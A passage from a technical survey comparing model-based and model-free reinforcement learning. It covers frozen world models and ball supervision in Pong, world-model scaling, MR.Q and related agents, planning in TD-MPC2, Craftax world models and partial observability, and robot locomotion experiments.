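| Agent | Frozen at 50% of usual length | Frozen at 75% | Frozen at 100% | Never frozen |
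|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.0 |
| DIAMOND | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 20.8 |
| TWISTER | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 |
| Simulus | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| STORM | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

The results only partly support the hypothesis. Freezing the model hurt DreamerV3 badly. The reproduced DreamerV3 scored −5.5 after the usual amount of training, so further practice in a frozen model probably made its existing policy worse. DIAMOND and TWISTER also did worse after freezing, but the earliest freeze hurt them least. Simulus did better with a frozen model than without one.

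Lu and colleagues describe STORM's results as non-monotonic, but its final returns do follow the predicted order, with earlier freezing reducing them more. Freezing the model at the usual end of training barely affected returns, even though a new policy trained in such a model had learned nothing. A good policy can apparently continue training in a model that is inadequate for training a new one, possibly because it mostly visits situations that the model predicts well.

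### Extra supervision on the ball

In Pong, the ball covers only a few pixels, so a model can lose it without much increase in its average image error. SimPLe's developers had addressed a similar problem by ignoring pixels that the model already predicted well. Lu and colleagues instead used an image segmentation program to mark the ball and added a separate penalty for errors there:

total error = usual error + λ · (average squared error over the ball's pixels)

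Because the second term is an average, it does not shrink when the ball is small. The weight λ controls how much it matters.

They trained world models with and without this term on the same 100,000 steps of Pong, collected by the reproduced DIAMOND agent. They then trained a new policy entirely inside each world model, from its predicted images. All policies used the same learning method, and the results are averages over three world-model seeds.

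| World model | Usual training | With ball supervision |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Ball supervision helped four of the five models but not STORM, whose main problem was its response to actions. None of the policies came close to winning consistently.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Lu and colleagues tried three values of λ for each model and reported the one with the best return in the same test. Other values often removed the benefit. With the largest λ, for example, DIAMOND's result fell to −20.8. The method also requires someone to know in advance which object matters.

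The choice of training data could matter more than the extra supervision. When the data came from the reproduced STORM agent instead, Simulus's model produced a policy with a return of 1.0 without ball supervision, almost 18 points more than with DIAMOND's data. Adding ball supervision raised the return only to 2.8. But DIAMOND's own model did about ten points worse on STORM's data, so neither dataset was better for every model.

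### When larger world models help

The DreamerV3 model in these tests has 13 times as many parameters as Simulus's, yet Simulus has twice the IQM. Such comparisons say little about the effect of size, because the agents differ in many other ways. Jooyeon Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, isolated this effect by training one simple design at different sizes. The models had between 2 and 96 layers, or about 6 million to 300 million parameters, and learned from 100,000 fixed transitions per game. Kim measured their prediction errors on data kept out of training:

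| Effect of a larger model | Number of games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions improve | 12 | Assault, Boxing, Demon Attack |
| Predictions get worse beyond a moderate size | 6 | Amidar, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man |
| Almost no effect beyond a small size | 6 | Freeway, Seaquest |
| Predictions get worse, then better again | 2 | Pong, Qbert |

In Amidar, where several enemies move through a maze, models with 8 to 12 layers did best. In Freeway, where cars move at constant speeds, four layers were enough.

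Predictions in Pong followed a pattern called double descent, in which they improved up to 8 layers, got worse from 12 to 48, and were best at 96. The usual explanation is that a model just large enough to fit its training data also fits the noise in it, while a much larger model can fit it more smoothly. Kim suggests that even the largest models were too small to reach this second improvement in Amidar. But models with only four layers already fitted Amidar's training data almost perfectly, so Kim's explanation is uncertain.

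The model size that was best for prediction also tended to be best for learning a policy. In Amidar and Qbert, policies did better when they trained in a 12-layer model than in a larger one. In Demon Attack, 48 layers were better than 24. In Kung Fu Master, size made little difference to either the predictions or the policy.

Kim also trained a single model on all 26 games, with up to 1.2 billion parameters. Once the model was large enough to fit the training data, making it larger never worsened its predictions for any game. But it predicted the games for which results are shown less accurately than models of the same size trained on one game each. The combined model also had 26 times as much data, which could explain why it overfitted less. To separate the effect of variety from that of more data, Kim kept the total at 100,000 transitions and replaced half of the Amidar data with data from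 Assault. Predictions for Amidar then improved with model size up to 48 layers, so variety seems to help even without extra data. Replacing half with data from Gopher had a much weaker effect.

Kim's experiments also show that policies can learn well inside a fixed model trained on 100,000 transitions. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert that collected the data scores 1, policies trained only in the models had a median score of 0.77. Lu and colleagues' frozen models did much worse in most games, and the difference in data is a likely reason. Kim's data came from PPO agents that had trained for up to about 100 million steps. These agents acted mostly at random at first and gradually less so, so the data covered both mistakes and advanced play. An agent that starts from nothing has to find the advanced parts of a game within its own 100,000 steps. Kim's results show what a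 model can learn from good data, but the 100,000 steps don't include the training needed to obtain such data.

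## MR.Q: learning to predict without simulating

Lu and colleagues found strong Atari agents whose world models were too poor to train a new policy. One possible explanation is that training a world model helps mainly by giving the network useful features. To predict what happens next, a network has to pick out the parts of an observation that affect the future, and a critic can learn more easily from those features than from raw pixels or joint angles. (This can't explain DIAMOND, whose policy learns from generated images rather than the model's features.) If that is right, an agent could get most of the benefit by learning to predict, without training on simulated experience.

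MR.Q, which Scott Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way. The name stands for model-based representations for Q-learning.

### The encoder and its loss

MR.Q's encoder has three parts:

1. A state encoder turns the observation s into a list of 512 numbers, z_s.
2. A second network combines z_s with an action a into another 512 numbers, z_sa.
3. A single linear layer uses z_sa to predict the next state's features, the reward and whether the episode ends.

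During training, the encoder starts from a stored state and predicts five steps ahead using the actions the agent really took. The loss adds up the errors over these steps:

L = Σ [ (ẑ_t − z̄_t)² + 0.1 · CE(r̂_t, r_t) + 0.1 · (d̂_t − d_t)² ]

Here ẑ_t is the prediction of the next state's features, and z̄_t is what a slightly older copy of the encoder computes from the real next state. In the last term, d_t is 1 if the episode ends and 0 otherwise.

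CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from a target. The network assigns a probability to each of 65 possible reward values, which lie close together near zero and far apart towards ±22,000. A reward of 0.3 falls between the values 0 and 0.37, so the target puts 18% on the first and 82% on the second. Predicting rewards this way makes the loss much less sensitive to reward scale, which caused MBPO's trouble.

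The rest of the agent resembles TD3. Its critics take z_sa as input, and their targets sum three stored rewards before bootstrapping. The agent makes one update per environment step. The critics' errors do not change the encoder, so the features depend only on the prediction losses. *Beyond Isolation* (2026), which adopts the same procedure, notes that updating the encoder separately and only periodically gives the critic stable features. MR.Q never trains its critics or policy on predicted states, and it does not look ahead when it acts.

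### Why predictive features suit a critic

With fixed linear features, a linear model gives the same values as learning directly from the data it was fitted to. The model can improve on replay only if learning it also changes the features.

The scalar control problem from earlier shows which features are useful. The state follows x′ = 0.9x + w, the cost is x² and the discount factor is 0.95. The feature x predicts its own next value, which is 0.9x on average, but no multiple of x gives the cost. The feature x², together with a constant, predicts both, since the cost is x² and the next x² is on average 0.81x² plus the noise variance. The value, 4.34x² plus a constant, is then linear in these features. An encoder trained only to predict its own next features could learn only x, so the reward loss is needed as well.

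The main theoretical result behind MR.Q extends this to imperfect features. Take a fixed policy, and suppose that a linear function of z_sa predicts the expected reward with an error of at most ε_r and the expected next features z_s′a′ with an error of at most ε_z. These predictions imply a linear value function with some weights w, whose length is |w|. Its error is at most

(ε_r + γ |w| ε_z) / (1 − γ)

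Each step contributes an error of at most ε_r directly and at most γ|w|ε_z through the value of the next state. The discounted sum over all steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and perfect feature predictions, a reward error of 0.001 can become a value error of 0.1.

The agent doesn't meet these conditions exactly. The error limits must hold for every state and action, while training only reduces the average error on stored transitions. MR.Q also predicts the next state's features instead of z_s′a′, because z_s′a′ depends on the policy's next action, and it passes z_sa to a nonlinear critic. The bound doesn't establish how much data the encoder needs to learn good features.

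### Results on 118 tasks

MR.Q used the same hyperparameters on five Gym tasks, 28 Control Suite tasks with measurements as input, the same 28 tasks with images as input, and 57 Atari games. It trained for a million steps in Gym, 500,000 in the Control Suite and 2.5 million on Atari.

In the Control Suite, MR.Q did at least as well as DreamerV3 and the planning agent TD-MPC2, and far better than PPO. In Gym, it beat all three but scored lower than TD7, a specialised agent. TD7 also learns features by predicting the next state, so losing to it isn't evidence against predictive features. On Atari, DreamerV3 scored higher than MR.Q, but it had 43 times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of model size.

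MR.Q is also faster, especially when it only has to act:

| | MR.Q | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, HalfCheetah | 4.1 million | 5.5 million | 9.7 million |
| Frames per second, training | 49 | 14 | 18 |
| Frames per second, acting only | 1,900 | 27 | 236 |
| Parameters, Atari | 4.4 million | | 187.3 million |

### What the predictive losses add

Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added predictive features to PPO and trained it on HalfCheetah and Humanoid with four network sizes. PPO did better with the features at every size. Without them, larger networks brought little or no benefit. (Fujimoto is a co-author of this paper and of the two other studies of MR.Q discussed below, so this evidence is not fully independent.)

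The main experiments trained a single MR.Q agent on many tasks at once, with a text instruction for each task, and compared it with Newt, an agent that plans with a world model shared across tasks. Both agents trained for 10 million steps, a tenth of the budget in Newt's original tests. MR.Q matched or beat Newt on all ten groups of tasks. In a combined run on 200 tasks, MR.Q scored 0.11 to Newt's 0.08 after 2 million steps, but the two finished at a similar level. Both agents then trained on each of 28 new tasks separately, for 200,000 steps per task. MR.Q averaged 0.62 to Newt's 0.55 and scored higher on 17 of the 28 tasks.

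To find out how much the features contributed, Obando-Ceron and colleagues removed the encoder and gave TD3 the raw measurements and the instruction. MR.Q did better than this version in three of four groups of tasks and about as well in the fourth. The encoder also made the network's features more varied. In two groups, describing 95% of the variation in the features took 89 and 66 independent directions with the encoder, but only 21 and 15 without it.

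However, TD3 without the encoder also matched or beat Newt in all four groups. Predictive features therefore can't be the whole reason for MR.Q's lead over Newt, although the paper calls representation learning the primary driver of performance. Newt may need more data than this budget allows. Removing the encoder removes several network layers as well as the predictive losses, so a stricter test would keep the encoder and train it only on the critic's errors.

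An encoder could predict the next state's features perfectly by giving every state the same features, but those features would be useless. MR.Q's reward loss prevents this extreme case, but the encoder could still lose details that matter only for later rewards. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that bringing predicted and actual features closer together does not necessarily increase the information they share.

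Their agent, DR.Q, adds a loss that requires each prediction to be more similar to its own next state than to the other next states in the batch. It also replays recent, surprising transitions more often. Across 73 control tasks, DR.Q had a higher average score than MR.Q on every benchmark, by 27% on image-based Control Suite tasks. In tests on four tasks, removing the new loss generally made DR.Q worse, so better predictive features seem to explain part of the gain.

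### TD-MPC2: planning with a similar model

TD-MPC2 learns a latent model much like MR.Q's, except that the critic's errors also train its encoder. Its critic learns from real transitions too. The main difference is how it chooses actions:

1. It generates 512 plans of three actions each. The policy proposes 24 of them, and the rest are random.
2. The model predicts the outcome of each plan. A plan's score is the sum of its predicted rewards plus the critic's value for the last state.
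3. It takes a weighted average of the best 64 plans and generates new random plans around it.
4. After six rounds, it picks one of the best plans, takes the first action and starts again.

This adds up to about 9,200 predicted steps before every action, which explains why TD-MPC2 acts so slowly.

MR.Q and TD-MPC2 are so similar that *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) could add TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and remove it from TD-MPC2. Planning made MR.Q worse on 16 of the 17 tasks tested, 12 of which were from Control Suite and five from Gym. It improved TD-MPC2 on 11 of the Control Suite tasks but only one of the Gym tasks. MR.Q's model predicted the next features more accurately than TD-MPC2's on most tasks, so model errors do not explain why planning hurt MR.Q.

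Chang and colleagues found a more likely cause in the critic, which can overestimate the value of actions the agent has never tried, as in the MAD-TD experiments. Adding a planner makes this more likely because the planner chooses the stored actions, while the critic's targets still use the policy's action in the next state. The planner then tends to choose plans that end in overvalued states. In nearly every environment, adding the planner to MR.Q made the critic overestimate the returns. Using the planner's actions in the targets would avoid the mismatch but require 256 searches per update.

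Random search can also fail even when its predictions are perfect. Suppose only one of ten actions is right at every step, and any mistake makes reward impossible. Then 1,000 random plans have a 63% chance of including the right three-step sequence, but only a one in 10 million chance of including the right ten-step sequence. An agent that followed a correct critic instead would choose the right action every time. TD-MPC2's short plans and the policy's suggestions reduce this problem.

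### Planning with a more cautious critic

Chang and colleagues' own agent, MRS.Q, adds the planner to MR.Q but trains ten critics and uses the lowest of their estimates, both in the targets and when scoring plans. They compared it with other agents after a million steps on benchmarks including HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot with or without detailed hands. In the table, a Gym score of 1 matches TD3, and the other scores are returns divided by 1,000. SimbaV2 is a recent model-free agent.

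| Agent | Planner | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| SimbaV2 | No | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| MR.Q with planner | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

TD-MPC2's low Gym average comes mostly from tasks where an episode can end early. On Humanoid, which is one of these tasks, TD-MPC2 scored 297 and MR.Q scored 10,223. The scores were much closer on HalfCheetah, where episodes cannot end early, with 11,188 for TD-MPC2 and 12,939 for MR.Q. The result also depends on the implementation, because Chang and colleagues used one version of TD-MPC2 for all tasks, while MR.Q's developers had used a separate version for tasks with early endings.

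Predicting the end of an episode matters more for an agent that plans. Lyu and colleagues dropped this prediction from DR.Q and saw no effect, but Chang and colleagues gave it ten times its usual weight in MRS.Q.

The cleanest test of planning compares MR.Q with and without the planner. Planning helped on only one of the four benchmarks, the humanoid with hands. MRS.Q's gain on those tasks was much larger, which suggests that planning can add a lot to predictive features when the critic is more cautious. But MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in its number of critics and several settings. Chang and colleagues did not report scores for MR.Q with ten critics and no planner, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from planning. On HalfCheetah, MR.Q took 10 hours to train, or 16 with ten critics, while TD-MPC2 took 45 and MRS.Q took 53.

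Simulated training data can help even when an agent already learns predictive features. In the MAD-TD experiments, an agent trained with simulated data did better on the dog tasks than one trained without it, though both learned features from a world model.

### Is MR.Q model-based?

MR.Q learns a world model but uses its predictions only to train features, so it is model-free by the definition used so far. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the field as combining planning and learning, which would also exclude MR.Q. Chang and colleagues call MR.Q model-free, though they say it learns a dynamics model. Lyu and colleagues see features trained this way as combining model-based and model-free approaches.

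The definition of "model-based" changes what the experiments imply about data efficiency. If learning to predict is enough to make an agent model-based, MR.Q's lead over TD3 without an encoder is evidence that models save data. BBF would then be model-based too, because it learns to predict its own future features, and would no longer be an example of a model-free agent that matches world models on Atari.

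If an agent counts as model-based only when it also plans or practises with its predictions, MR.Q is model-free, and it can match or beat TD-MPC2 on many tasks with the same amount of data. The benefit of a model is then what planning or simulation adds to an agent like MR.Q. In Chang and colleagues' tests, that effect ranged from a large loss in Gym to a gain on the humanoid with hands. Switching on the planner makes MR.Q model-based under this definition, even though its encoder still trains on the same predictions.

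## Craftax: a large world seen only in part

In most of the tasks so far, the agent observes nearly everything it needs. Four Atari frames usually reveal where objects are and how they move, and joint angles and speeds describe a simulated robot almost completely. In Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, each episode takes place on a new, randomly generated map of 64 by 64 tiles (*SCALAR*, 2026). The agent sees only the 7 by 9 tiles around it, or 1.5% of the map. It also sees its inventory, the light level and its own health, food, drink and energy (*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, 2026).

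The game is a fast near-copy of an older game, Crafter. In both, the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it unlocks each of 22 achievements. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the achievements depend on each other in chains up to eight levels deep. To collect a diamond, for example, the agent must first gather wood, place a table, make stone tools and mine iron. The agent also needs to remember where it saw water or iron, because these places soon leave the screen.

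### Belief states

When an observation does not reveal the whole state, an ideal agent keeps a belief state, which gives the probability of every possible state given all past observations and actions. After an action a and a new observation o, the agent updates its belief b as follows:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over the previous states s, and T is the probability that the world moves from s to s′. O is the probability of observing o in state s′, so states that fit the new observation get more weight. The symbol ∝ means the agent then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

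Suppose two rooms look identical and each contains a chest. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 in room A and −1 in room B, while leaving either room gives 0.2. The agent enters both rooms equally often, and a sign outside names the room correctly 80% of the time.

A memoryless model predicts from the current picture alone. If it outputs a single prediction, it learns the average of the two outcomes, which is a reward of 0 and a blend of two pictures. Neither ever occurs. An agent that trusts this model always leaves and earns 0.2. (A model that samples one of the outcomes produces realistic pictures, but the average reward for opening the chest is still 0.)

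An agent that remembers the sign does better. After a sign for room A, its belief in A is 0.8, so opening the chest is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After a sign for room B, it leaves. On average it earns 0.4, twice as much as the memoryless agent. If a second, independent sign also pointed to A, the belief would rise to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

A memoryless critic makes the same mistake as the memoryless model, because its value for opening the chest also settles at 0. Both kinds of agent therefore need memory under partial observability, which does not by itself favour either. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) points out that computing exact belief states requires known dynamics and is feasible only in the simplest problems. In practice, agents use a recurrent network or a transformer to summarise the history.

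### A recurrent baseline and a world model

In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) first built a better model-free agent, which trains with PPO and uses a recurrent network as its memory. They found it crucial to keep this memory small, so that it holds only what the current image does not show. After a million environment steps, the agent reached 55.49% of the maximum reward, compared with 46.91% for the best earlier model-free agent, which had no memory.

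They then added a transformer world model and trained the agent in a loop:

1. The agent plays 48 copies of the game for 96 steps each, which gives 4,608 environment steps.
2. PPO updates the policy on this real data.
3. The world model trains on 20-step sequences from a buffer of the latest 128,000 observations.
4. PPO also trains the policy on 150 batches of simulated rollouts. Each batch has 48 rollouts of 20 steps, which start from stored observations.

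Dedieu and colleagues begin the fourth step only after a warm-up of 200,000 environment steps, which gives the model time to become reasonably accurate. From then on, the agent takes about 31 simulated steps for every real one, or 25 million simulated steps in total. DreamerV3, by contrast, trains its policy only on simulated rollouts.

Two changes improved the model's predictions. The first was a different way of turning images into tokens. Earlier token models learned a set of codes for the whole image, and the meaning of these codes shifted during training. Dedieu and colleagues instead cut the image into 81 squares that match the game's tiles. The program stores each new kind of square it encounters and never changes it, so the transformer's prediction targets stay the same throughout training.

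The second change is joint prediction of the next frame. The model processes all 81 positions together and predicts their next tokens at once, whereas transformers usually generate tokens one at a time, each based on the tokens before it. Joint prediction was more accurate and cut total training time by almost half.

The table gives results after a million steps. Reward is the average share of achievements unlocked, ignoring small bonuses and penalties for health.

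| Agent | Reward (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, memory removed | 41.82 | 8.33 |
| Model-free with memory | 55.49 | 16.77 |
| World model, policy trained only on simulated data | 31.93 | 4.98 |
| + real data for the policy | 43.36 | 8.85 |
| + separate tokens for each square | 58.92 | 19.36 |
| + fixed codes for the squares | 64.96 | 25.55 |
| + joint prediction | 67.42 | 27.91 |
| DreamerV3 | 53.2 | 14.5 |
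| Human experts | 65.0 | 50.5 |

The first two versions with a world model did worse than the model-free agent. A world model reduced the data the agent needed only once the model's tokens suited the game.

The final agent has a higher reward than the human experts but a much lower score. The score is a geometric mean of the success rates, which penalises an agent for achievements it rarely unlocks. An agent that always unlocks 11 achievements and never unlocks the other 11 has a reward of 50% but a score of 9%. An agent that unlocks each achievement half the time has 50% on both. The human and DreamerV3 results come from the original Crafter, which may differ slightly from Craftax-classic. In Dedieu and colleagues' run on Craftax-classic, DreamerV3 reached 47.18%.

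### What the ablations show

Dedieu and colleagues also changed one part of the finished agent at a time. The ranges are standard errors over ten runs.

| Change to the full agent | Reward (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42 ± 0.55 |
| No warm-up | 33.54 ± 10.09 |
| No real data for the policy | 55.02 ± 5.34 |
| Tokens predicted one at a time | 64.96 ± 1.13 |
| Learned codes for the squares | 60.66 ± 1.38 |
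| Learned codes for the whole image | 45.86 ± 1.42 |
| Squares of 5 pixels instead of 7 | 57.28 ± 1.14 |
| Squares of 9 pixels instead of 7 | 45.55 ± 0.88 |
| Raw pixel values instead of codes | 21.20 ± 0.55 |

Leaving out the warm-up halves the reward. The standard error of 10 points implies a standard deviation of about 32 across runs, so some runs probably collapsed while others learned well. Even with the warm-up, performance dips when training on simulated rollouts starts, because the rollouts do not yet match the real game.

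The collapse with raw pixel values may happen because the model averages incompatible futures, as in the two-room example. With codes, it can instead give each possible future a probability and sample one.

The paper calls the results with other square sizes competitive, but with 9-pixel squares the agent scored about ten points lower than the model-free agent. The method therefore depends on knowing the size of the game's tiles.

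Dedieu and colleagues chose rollouts of 20 steps because longer sequences did not fit into memory. They say that multi-step rollouts helped, in line with earlier work in which one-step Dyna was no better than replay. But they report no numerical test of rollout length, so their results do not show whether 5 or 50 steps would have been better.

### Later results

The final version of the paper by Dedieu and colleagues, published at a conference later in 2025, reports 69.66%. Kim and colleagues, who used the agent as a baseline, mention a slow variant that required too much compute to train. The higher figure may come from this variant.

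Kim and colleagues' method, ITC, which copies tokens from the previous frame, raised the record to 72.46% after a million steps. After half a million, it had reached 63.10%, compared with 54.32% for Dedieu and colleagues' agent with the same settings. Most of the final gain, however, came from giving the transformer each token's row, column and time step, which raised the reward from 68.55% to 71.85%. Copying tokens added only 0.61 points. Kim and colleagues describe this difference in reward as statistically significant, but the standard errors are 0.63 and 0.45 points, so chance could easily explain it.

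On the original Crafter, Burchi and Timofte (2025) also surpassed human experts with a world model, but they used 10 million steps (*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*). Their agent unlocked all 22 achievements at least once during evaluation.

### Memory, prediction targets or simulated practice?

The full agent's 12-point lead over the model-free agent could come from better memory, the many prediction targets, or extra practice in simulation. The ablations only partly separate these explanations.

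Both agents use the same recurrent policy, so the policy's memory design cannot explain the lead. That memory does explain much of the baseline's strength, since removing it lowers the baseline's score by 14 points. In Dedieu and colleagues' tests, a large network without memory did worse than a small one, which scored 47.40%. The world model also has a memory, because it predicts from up to 20 steps of history. Nobody tested the world model with only a single frame, so the contribution of its memory is unknown.

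Prediction targets can help an agent learn what to remember. An episode offers at most 22 achievement rewards, while the world model has 81 tokens to predict at every step. In MR.Q, prediction targets train the features that the critic uses. Here the policy and the world model are separate networks, so predicting tokens cannot directly improve the policy's features or memory. It can help only by making the rollouts more realistic. The token ablations show that this realism matters a great deal, but they cannot separate the benefit of good prediction targets from the benefit of practicing in a good simulation.

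The evidence is strongest for simulated practice. Without steps 3 and 4 of the loop, the method reduces to the model-free agent, apart from a difference in how the learning rate changes over time. Most of the 12 points therefore come from training on rollouts. But simulated practice also means more training, adding 150 policy updates to the 32 that the model-free agent makes for every 4,608 environment steps. As with SimPLe on Atari, a fair test would include an agent that makes as many updates on replayed data. PPO cannot easily do this because it needs fresh data, and Dedieu and colleagues leave off-policy learning to future work.

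### How strong model-free agents with memory can be

For years, papers on partial observability reported that model-free agents with recurrent networks performed poorly. Ni and colleagues found that the implementations were often to blame. They improved a few design choices:

- The policy and the critic each have their own recurrent network. A shared one produced larger gradients and slowed learning.
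- The networks also receive past rewards where these are informative, which raised returns by up to 30%.
- The agent learns off-policy with TD3 or SAC, and the length of history it trains on suits the task.

This agent was more data-efficient and reached a better final performance than the specialised methods on 18 of 21 environments from six earlier papers. On simulated robots with some of their measurements hidden, it beat the specialised method VRM, which learns a model to infer the hidden state. The comparison is old and most of its tasks are much simpler than Craftax, but it shows how easily a weak baseline can make a specialised method look necessary.

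Recurrent baselines can still be improved. In *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026) replaced the recurrent part of a PPO agent with one whose memory consists of complex numbers. Its updates preserve the length of the memory vector, so old information does not automatically fade or grow out of control. On some tasks, including a version of Craftax with the inventory hidden, this agent earned up to two or three times as much reward as the baselines. The Craftax runs lasted 100 million steps, so they provide little evidence about learning from one million.

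An agent with memory can also score better for reasons other than remembering more. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) hid some measurements from recurrent agents that control simulated robots. These agents often beat memoryless agents that received every measurement, so the recurrent network must have helped in some way besides remembering, perhaps by making training easier. Part of the 14-point gain from adding memory in Craftax-classic could also come from such an effect.

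Tao and colleagues therefore recommend tasks in which extra information clearly improves performance when other factors stay the same. When they hid the inventory in Crafter, three memory-based agents did better than an agent without memory but worse than one that could see the inventory.

### Changing what the agent can see

The most direct test would compare model-based and model-free agents on the same task with different amounts of hidden information. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built suitable tasks. Each of ten games, including Tetris and Minesweeper, has a version that shows the full state and one that hides part of it. The rules and the actions are identical. They define two measures:

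observability gap = return with memory, full view − return with memory, partial view

memory bias = return with memory, full view − return without memory, full view

Suppose a memoryless agent scores 0.8 with a full view. One memory design scores 0.7 with a full view and 0.5 with a partial view, and a second scores 0.6 and 0.5. The two designs score the same with a partial view, but the first has a gap of 0.2 and a bias of −0.1, while the second has a gap of 0.1 and a bias of −0.2. The second therefore copes better with hidden information but makes learning harder in general.

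Wang and colleagues tested seven memory designs. In two of the games, they also varied memory size, and larger memories tended to reduce the gap but worsen the bias. Even when agents had a full view, which makes the past irrelevant, their value estimates depended on old observations. Unfamiliar events could therefore disturb an agent's behaviour long afterwards.

All of these agents were model-free. No comparison published in 2025 or 2026 appears to vary observability in this way for both model-based and model-free agents, so it is unknown whether hiding information increases or reduces the benefit of a world model. The benefit could increase if learning to predict teaches the agent what to remember, or decrease if the model has to infer too much.

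### Which kinds of complexity hurt a model

Mistaking an iron tile for the stone around it adds little to a model's pixel error, even though the difference can be decisive, as with the ball in Pong. If the model instead predicts a code for each tile, iron and stone have different codes, so confusing them counts as a wrong prediction. This probably explains part of the large gain from dividing the image into tile-sized squares. Few other environments divide so neatly into tiles.

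Joint prediction can produce contradictory frames when creatures move at random. If a cow is equally likely to step left or right and the model samples the two tiles independently, the cow appears on both a quarter of the time and on neither a quarter of the time. Kim and colleagues found that Dedieu and colleagues' model predicted the whole next frame correctly in 61% of transitions without randomly moving creatures, but in only 34% of those with them. ITC raised these figures to 65% and 38%. Burchi and Timofte's model instead refines its tokens in three passes, which makes it less likely to sample contradictory ones.

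Many of the remaining errors are harmless. When the agent steps to the side, seven new tiles come into view, and if it has never been there, the model's prediction of them can only be a guess. The agent can still practice in an invented forest if the forest obeys the rules of the game. Dedieu and colleagues' best model rarely broke these rules, although in one rollout the agent made a wooden sword without any wood.

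**Rare events.** Only 3% of stone tiles contain iron and 0.5% contain diamonds, and *SCALAR* reports that most baselines collect a diamond in just 35% to 40% of episodes. Even after 10 billion steps, a PPO agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) collected one in only 35% of episodes. As in Freeway, a world model can generate more training experience from a rare success, but it has little basis for predicting an event missing from its data. Dedieu and colleagues' buffer also discards old observations, so an early success disappears from the model's training data after 128,000 more steps.

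**Long memory.** The world model uses at most 20 steps of history, while that PPO agent's median episode lasted 632 steps. If the agent leaves a lake and returns 30 steps later, the model has to generate the shore again without access to the earlier view. All the versions that Dedieu and colleagues examined had trouble keeping the map consistent when the agent revisited a place. At the start of a simulated rollout, the policy's memory contains only the five preceding observations, so the policy cannot learn from simulated practice to use information from much earlier.

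The agent's discount factor of 0.925 partly hides this problem. A reward 20 steps away keeps 21% of its value, but one 100 steps away keeps only 0.04%. The agent therefore gains little by planning for the distant future, and short rollouts cover most of its objective.

The full version of Craftax combines these difficulties, with nine floors, more creatures and scarcer resources. After a million steps, Dedieu and colleagues' model-based agent earned 5.44% of the maximum reward and their model-free agent 4.63%. The model-based agent's relative advantage was 17%, similar to the 21% in Craftax-classic, but both agents had learned little of the game. ITC later reached 7.09%.

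## Physical robots: where each environment step is expensive

A robot that acts 20 times a second would need about 14 hours of constant movement to take a million steps, the budget in most of the Craftax comparisons. People would also have to spend time picking it up after falls and repairing it. Two results from 2022 repeated the pattern from Atari, in which a world model succeeded and a model-free agent soon reached a similar result with less data.

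### Walking in an hour, then in 20 minutes

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, without a simulator, using the world-model agent Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3. The robot started on its back, rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and could walk after an hour. SAC, the model-free baseline, learned to roll over but not to stand.

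Later that year, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained the same type of robot without a world model. It learned to walk in fewer than 20,000 environment steps, or about 17 minutes of data. With resets and other delays, training took 20 minutes.

| | Wu and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Roll over, stand up and walk | Walk |
| Starting pose | On its back | On its feet |
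| Actions | Target angles for 12 joints, 20 times a second | The same, but within a narrow range |
| Reward | Five parts, for being upright, for three features of a standing pose and for speed; each counts only once the earlier ones are nearly complete | Forward speed, minus a penalty for turning |
| After a fall | The robot has to get up by itself | A separate policy, learned earlier, puts it back on its feet |
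| Environment steps | About 72,000 | Under 20,000 |
| Training runs | 1 | 4 on flat ground, plus other surfaces |

The two times are not a controlled comparison. The robot running Dreamer spent roughly the first 25 minutes learning to roll over and stand up, which the other robot never had to learn. Wu and colleagues also smoothed the commands to protect the motors, and Smith and colleagues found in simulation that such smoothing slows learning. Neither group tested the other's method on its own task.

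The second result does show that a robot can learn to walk with this little data without a world model. It also suggests that SAC's failure in the first experiment was not due to a limit of model-free learning in general.

### What made the model-free result possible

Smith and colleagues did not invent a new algorithm. They combined three things.

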